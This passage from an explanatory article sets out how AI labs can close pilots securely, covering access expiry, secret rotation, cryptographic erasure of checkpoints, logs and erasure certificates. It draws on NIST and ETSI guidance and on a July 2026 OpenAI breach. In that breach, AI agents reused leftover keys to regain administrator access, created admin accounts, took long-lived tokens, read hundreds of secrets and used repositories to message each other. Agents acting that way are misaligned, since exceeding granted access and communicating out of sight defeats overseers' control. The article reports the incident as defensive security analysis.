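Such leftovers can last a long time. Microsoft's storage link stayed open for nearly three years, and the xAI employee's key still worked almost two months after a warning. In July 2026, agents regained administrator access to an OpenAI service using key material that earlier agents had left behind. None of these cases involved a finished pilot that somebody forgot to close, and there appear to be no public figures on how often finished pilots lead to losses. But nobody installs security updates on an abandoned system, and the owner of a stolen account is unlikely to notice strange activity once they have stopped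 logging in.

### Published guidance and the close-down sequence

The main public guidance covers parts of the job, but none of it describes how an AI lab should close a pilot. SP 800-53, from the American standards agency NIST, is a catalogue of security controls with rules for accounts, transfers and departing staff. It is not specific to AI, but Thiergart and colleagues built their SL5 draft on it. The draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) explains how to erase data so that nobody can recover it. NIST published the final version in September 2025.

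Security agencies from five countries wrote *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) describes it as advice on externally developed systems, so it fits a partner running a lab's model better than the lab itself. ETSI's European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also covers the end of a system's life. According to AI News, it requires organisations that retire or transfer a model to involve the custodians of its data, who help ensure the secure disposal of data and configuration details.

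The table combines this guidance with inferences from public cases, which are in the last column.

| Step | Published basis | Inference for AI pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name an owner and an end date before the start | NIST, for accounts | One owner and one date for the whole pilot |
| 2. List every copy and account | NIST, for accounts; the EU Code, for weights | Include network openings and anything AI agents created |
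| 3. Revoke access | NIST | Close network openings at the same time |
| 4. Replace secrets | NIST, for shared credentials | Replace every secret the pilot could read |
| 5. Move or destroy checkpoints | Chandramouli and Hibbard; *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Give each pilot its own encryption key |
| 6. Preserve logs | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Save them before anyone wipes a machine |
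| 7. Obtain proof from partners | Chandramouli and Hibbard, for erasure certificates | Require the certificates in the contract |
| 8. Have someone outside the project verify the result | Chandramouli and Hibbard, for checking erasure | The checker's independence |

### Setting the end date

NIST tells organisations to assign managers for their accounts. A pilot also needs one person responsible for everything else, including the checkpoints. Otherwise, the security team may close the accounts but leave the checkpoints in place. If that person leaves the lab, someone else has to take over.

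Access granted for a pilot should end automatically on the pilot's end date. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an online copy of the catalogue, explains that temporary accounts should expire after a set period rather than "at the convenience of the system administrator". NIST lets each organisation choose the period. TAMU-CC's *AC-2(3) Account Management*, a rule at a Texas university, gives staff 24 hours to disable an account that has expired, no longer has an owner or has not been used for 180 days.

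An expiry date helps only if it is hard to change. Microsoft's link had one, and staff extended it by 30 years. A lab could let the owner propose an extension but require someone else to approve it.

A lab also has to make some decisions about erasure before the pilot starts. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise organisations to plan erasure before they reach the disposal stage, since the choice of storage determines which methods will work. If a lab starts a pilot on unencrypted storage, it can't use the fastest method, which is to destroy the encryption key.

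### Accounts and secrets

When a pilot ends, staff should list its accounts by inspecting the systems, because the project's own records may be incomplete. After the July breach, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. The agents had also obtained access tokens valid for a year, far longer than the test was likely to last. Staff would have missed all of these if they had checked only what they had set up themselves.

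For most of a lab's own staff, the end of a pilot is more like a transfer than a departure, because they still work for the lab but no longer need the same access. NIST says that when someone changes position, the organisation should review whether they still need their existing access, and that it should tell account managers when a person's need for access changes.

NIST suggests automatic notices when people leave, because in a large organisation not everyone who needs to know hears in time. If the lab is dismissing someone, it may need to disable their accounts before telling them. Contractors' staff are harder to track because the lab does not employ them, so NIST wants outside providers to report when anyone with the lab's credentials leaves or changes jobs. Without that report, a tester who left the contractor in the second week of a pilot could keep a working account until the pilot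 ended.

The lab should revoke access before it replaces secrets, because someone who still has access could read the new ones. NIST requires a process for changing shared credentials when a person leaves the group that uses them, because that person may have kept a copy.

When a pilot ends, the lab should replace every secret that the pilot's people or programs could read, even if there is no sign that they used it. This rule goes beyond NIST's text. The list of secrets can be long, since the July agents read 956 of them. Replacing a secret can also break other systems that depend on it, which is another reason to keep a pilot's secrets separate from the start.

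Network openings should close at the same time as the accounts. When OpenAI contained the breach, it deleted private links between its sandboxes and the service that gave them web content, and it later removed Artifactory from that environment. Once the pilot ends, nobody has a legitimate reason to use the old accounts, keys or connections, so an alert on any attempt to use them would cause few false alarms, unlike most alerts on a research cluster.

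### Erasing checkpoints

Deleting a file often leaves its contents on the drive. Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish three levels of erasure:

- Clearing overwrites data through the drive's ordinary commands and stops simple attempts at recovery.
- Purging makes recovery infeasible even with the best laboratory techniques, but can leave the drive usable.
- Destroying makes recovery equally infeasible and leaves the drive unusable.

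Clearing can miss data on flash drives because they have spare capacity that ordinary commands do not reach. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, but the user can access only 900. The other 124 gigabytes may still contain old data.

The most useful method for checkpoints is cryptographic erasure, a form of purging. The lab encrypts the weights before storing them and later destroys the key, which makes the stored file unreadable. Destroying the key typically takes a fraction of a second, even when overwriting terabytes would take hours. On cloud storage, cryptographic erasure may be the only workable method because the lab cannot reach the physical drives.

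Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against relying on cryptographic erasure if anyone stored sensitive data before encryption was turned on, or if nobody knows whether that happened. The method also requires destroying every copy of the key, including backups and copies held by others. The final version of their guidance, NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, adds advice on when an organisation may rely on keys managed outside the storage device.

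Cryptographic erasure also does not erase a copy that someone decrypted and saved elsewhere, so the lab still needs a complete list of copies. The draft describes drives that encrypt different sections with different keys so that a user can erase one section alone. This suggests that a lab using a separate key for each pilot could erase one pilot's checkpoints without affecting other experiments.

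### Logs, certificates and the final check

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends automatically and irretrievably deleting models and keys at the end of any process that exposes them. It also recommends keeping logs in storage where nobody can alter them. Both steps make sense because a thief can run a leftover model, and investigators need logs to find out whether a theft took place.

Logs come after checkpoints in the sequence because the erasure creates records worth keeping. Existing logs have to be saved earlier, since wiping a machine destroys any that are stored only there. OpenAI followed this principle on July 5, when it preserved the storage of the compromised Artifactory service as it took the service offline. Logs can contain passwords and models' answers, so the agencies recommend encrypting them too.

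A partner's assurance that it has deleted everything is weak evidence. Chandramouli and Hibbard describe a certificate that records each device's serial number, the erasure method, the tool, and who checked the result and when. They also point out that certificates show only that someone erased particular devices, not that the organisation erased every device it should have. The lab therefore has to compare the certificates with its own list of copies. Rented cloud storage may have no serial number that the partner can see, so the partner would have to record that the key was destroyed instead.

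The draft distinguishes verification, which checks whether the erasure tool finished without errors, from validation, which checks whether the data is actually gone. A magnetic eraser could run normally on a flash drive and leave the data intact, because flash memory does not store data magnetically. The partner can do the verification, but the lab should do the validation itself.

Someone outside the project should make the final decision, because the project's staff have reason to declare the job finished and are likely to overlook the same copies twice. The draft's description of the two checks does not require an outsider to decide.

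### OpenAI's quarantine of an internal model

OpenAI had to do much of this in a hurry with the internal research model behind most of the July attack. Responders began stopping the hacking test on July 19. OpenAI says that by July 23, staff had reported that all workloads using that family of models were shut down, and the company had locked down the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference related to the model, along with work on models derived from it. OpenAI does not explain what was still running on July 25 if the July 23 report was correct.

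On July 28, OpenAI said publicly that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model from research access. The next day, staff found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family. That checkpoint had received little traffic.

OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began replacing the keys that encrypt them. New keys protect a stored checkpoint from anyone who obtained the old ones, but not from someone who had already taken both the file and its key. OpenAI has not said how many copies it removed or whether it finished replacing the keys.

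The late discovery suggests that listing copies is the hardest step. Only a few OpenAI staff had used the model, and teams from across the company worked on the response. OpenAI still found another checkpoint six days after locking down the weights. An ordinary pilot would get much less attention when it closed.

The term "low-traffic" also suggests a reason for the delay, although OpenAI does not give one. Staff looking for activity will find the busiest copies first and will miss a checkpoint that nobody is running, because it produces no traffic. A search therefore has to cover storage as well as running programs. A register of copies kept from the first day of a pilot would make this easier.

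### Two hypothetical trials

How much work the sequence takes depends mainly on who holds the weights. Suppose a lab runs two 60-day trials. In one, 40 testers from a contractor send questions to a model on the lab's servers. In the other, a partner runs a 2-terabyte model on its own machines.

| Step | 40 testers with query access | Partner with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| End date | Accounts expire on day 60 | The partner's permission expires, but the model still runs |
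| List | Accounts, keys and saved answers | Also every server, drive and backup with a copy |
| Revoke access | The lab can do it alone | The lab cannot reach the partner's copies |
| Replace secrets | Keys the testers used or could read | Also the keys that encrypt the weights |
| Checkpoints | None outside the lab | The partner must erase them |
| Logs | Mostly on the lab's systems | Mostly on the partner's systems |
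| Proof | The lab's own account records, and a statement about saved answers | Certificates matched to a list of copies |

For the query-only trial, the end date matters most. The testers have 40 × 60 = 2,400 account-days of legitimate access. Under the Texas university's rule, accounts that expire on day 60 would stay open for at most another 40 account-days. If nobody had set an expiry date, the rule about inactive accounts would close them only after 180 days:

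40 accounts × 180 days = 7,200 account-days

That is three times as much access as the trial needed. The lab also cannot take back answers that testers have saved. If each tester sent 100 questions a day, the contractor could have 240,000 answers, so the contract should require the contractor to delete them.

The partner's trial is much harder to close. Suppose the partner keeps one stored copy, puts another on each of four servers and makes eight weekly backups, for a total of 13 copies. If there is a 1 percent chance of missing each copy, independently of the others, the probability that at least one survives is:

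1 − 0.99^13 ≈ 12 percent

If all 13 copies use an encryption key that only the lab controls, the lab can make them unreadable by destroying that key. But the partner's servers must decrypt the weights to run the model, so one dishonest employee could save a decrypted copy at any time during the 60 days. As with Miqu, no certificate at the end of the trial would recover that copy. If an account can only query the model, as in the Mythos Preview case, the lab can close it.

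### Pilots that become permanent

A successful pilot may never formally end. Its users come to depend on it, more people join, and the temporary arrangements become normal. Safeguards that the lab switched off for a small group of testers may stay off for everyone.

The simplest remedy is for the lab to either close the pilot or approve it as a new production system by the end date. Published guidance supports part of this. Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)* explains that organisations should treat major updates as significant changes and reassess security when they make them. Applying this rule to pilots is an inference, but moving from 40 testers to thousands of customers is surely as large a change as most updates.

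Whether such guidance applies to a system can also change when a pilot ends. Standards Norway describes an earlier ETSI specification, from April 2025, as not designed for academics who build and test systems only for research. A university pilot that became a permanent service would no longer fit that description.

Before a pilot gets fresh approval to continue, the lab should issue new accounts and secrets, so that nobody keeps access merely because they took part in the trial. It should also restore the safeguards it had switched off, connect the system to its production monitoring, and either end each security exception or justify it again. Someone outside the project should approve the result, since the people who built the system usually want to keep it running.

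When OpenAI let work resume after the July breach, it set conditions on the environment, network, prompts, monitoring and review. It did not automatically clear even lower-risk hacking tests.

A full review takes time, and staff may try to avoid it by calling a service a pilot indefinitely. Automatic expiry of the pilot's accounts makes that harder. To avoid cutting off people who depend on the service, a lab could allow one short extension while reviewers finish.

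### The case against deletion

A lab that thoroughly erases a pilot may destroy the evidence of what happened in it. Months can pass before anyone suspects a theft, and investigators, courts or regulators may then need the files. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents after the July breach. Chandramouli and Hibbard strongly advise checking record-keeping duties before erasing anything.

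Researchers also worry about reproducibility. If a lab destroys the only copy of a model that behaved dangerously, nobody can repeat the experiment or test whether a proposed safeguard would have worked. Training the model again would be expensive and might not produce the same behaviour.

These are good reasons to keep a copy, but they rarely justify leaving every copy where it was. The lab can move one copy to a restricted archive and destroy the rest, much as OpenAI did when it isolated its checkpoints and removed copies from research locations. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* recommends encrypting weights and keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a device that protects keys from being copied, until someone needs to decrypt the weights. If two people had to approve each use, investigators could still study the model, but a researcher could not casually copy it.

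Researchers can answer many questions from logs without the weights. OpenAI, for example, traced its models' growing attempts to probe infrastructure by reviewing the recorded reasoning and actions from millions of past runs. An archive should also include the code, data and settings, since researchers can't reproduce an experiment from a checkpoint alone.

A partner's copy is usually the easiest to give up, because the lab still has the original. But if the partner has trained the model further or may have tampered with it, that version could be evidence, and the lab should move a copy to its own archive before the partner erases anything.

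An archive gathers a lab's most dangerous models in one place, so a thief who got in could take several at once. Each archived checkpoint therefore needs an owner, a stated reason for keeping it and a review date, just as the pilot did. When the reason no longer applies, the lab can destroy the key.
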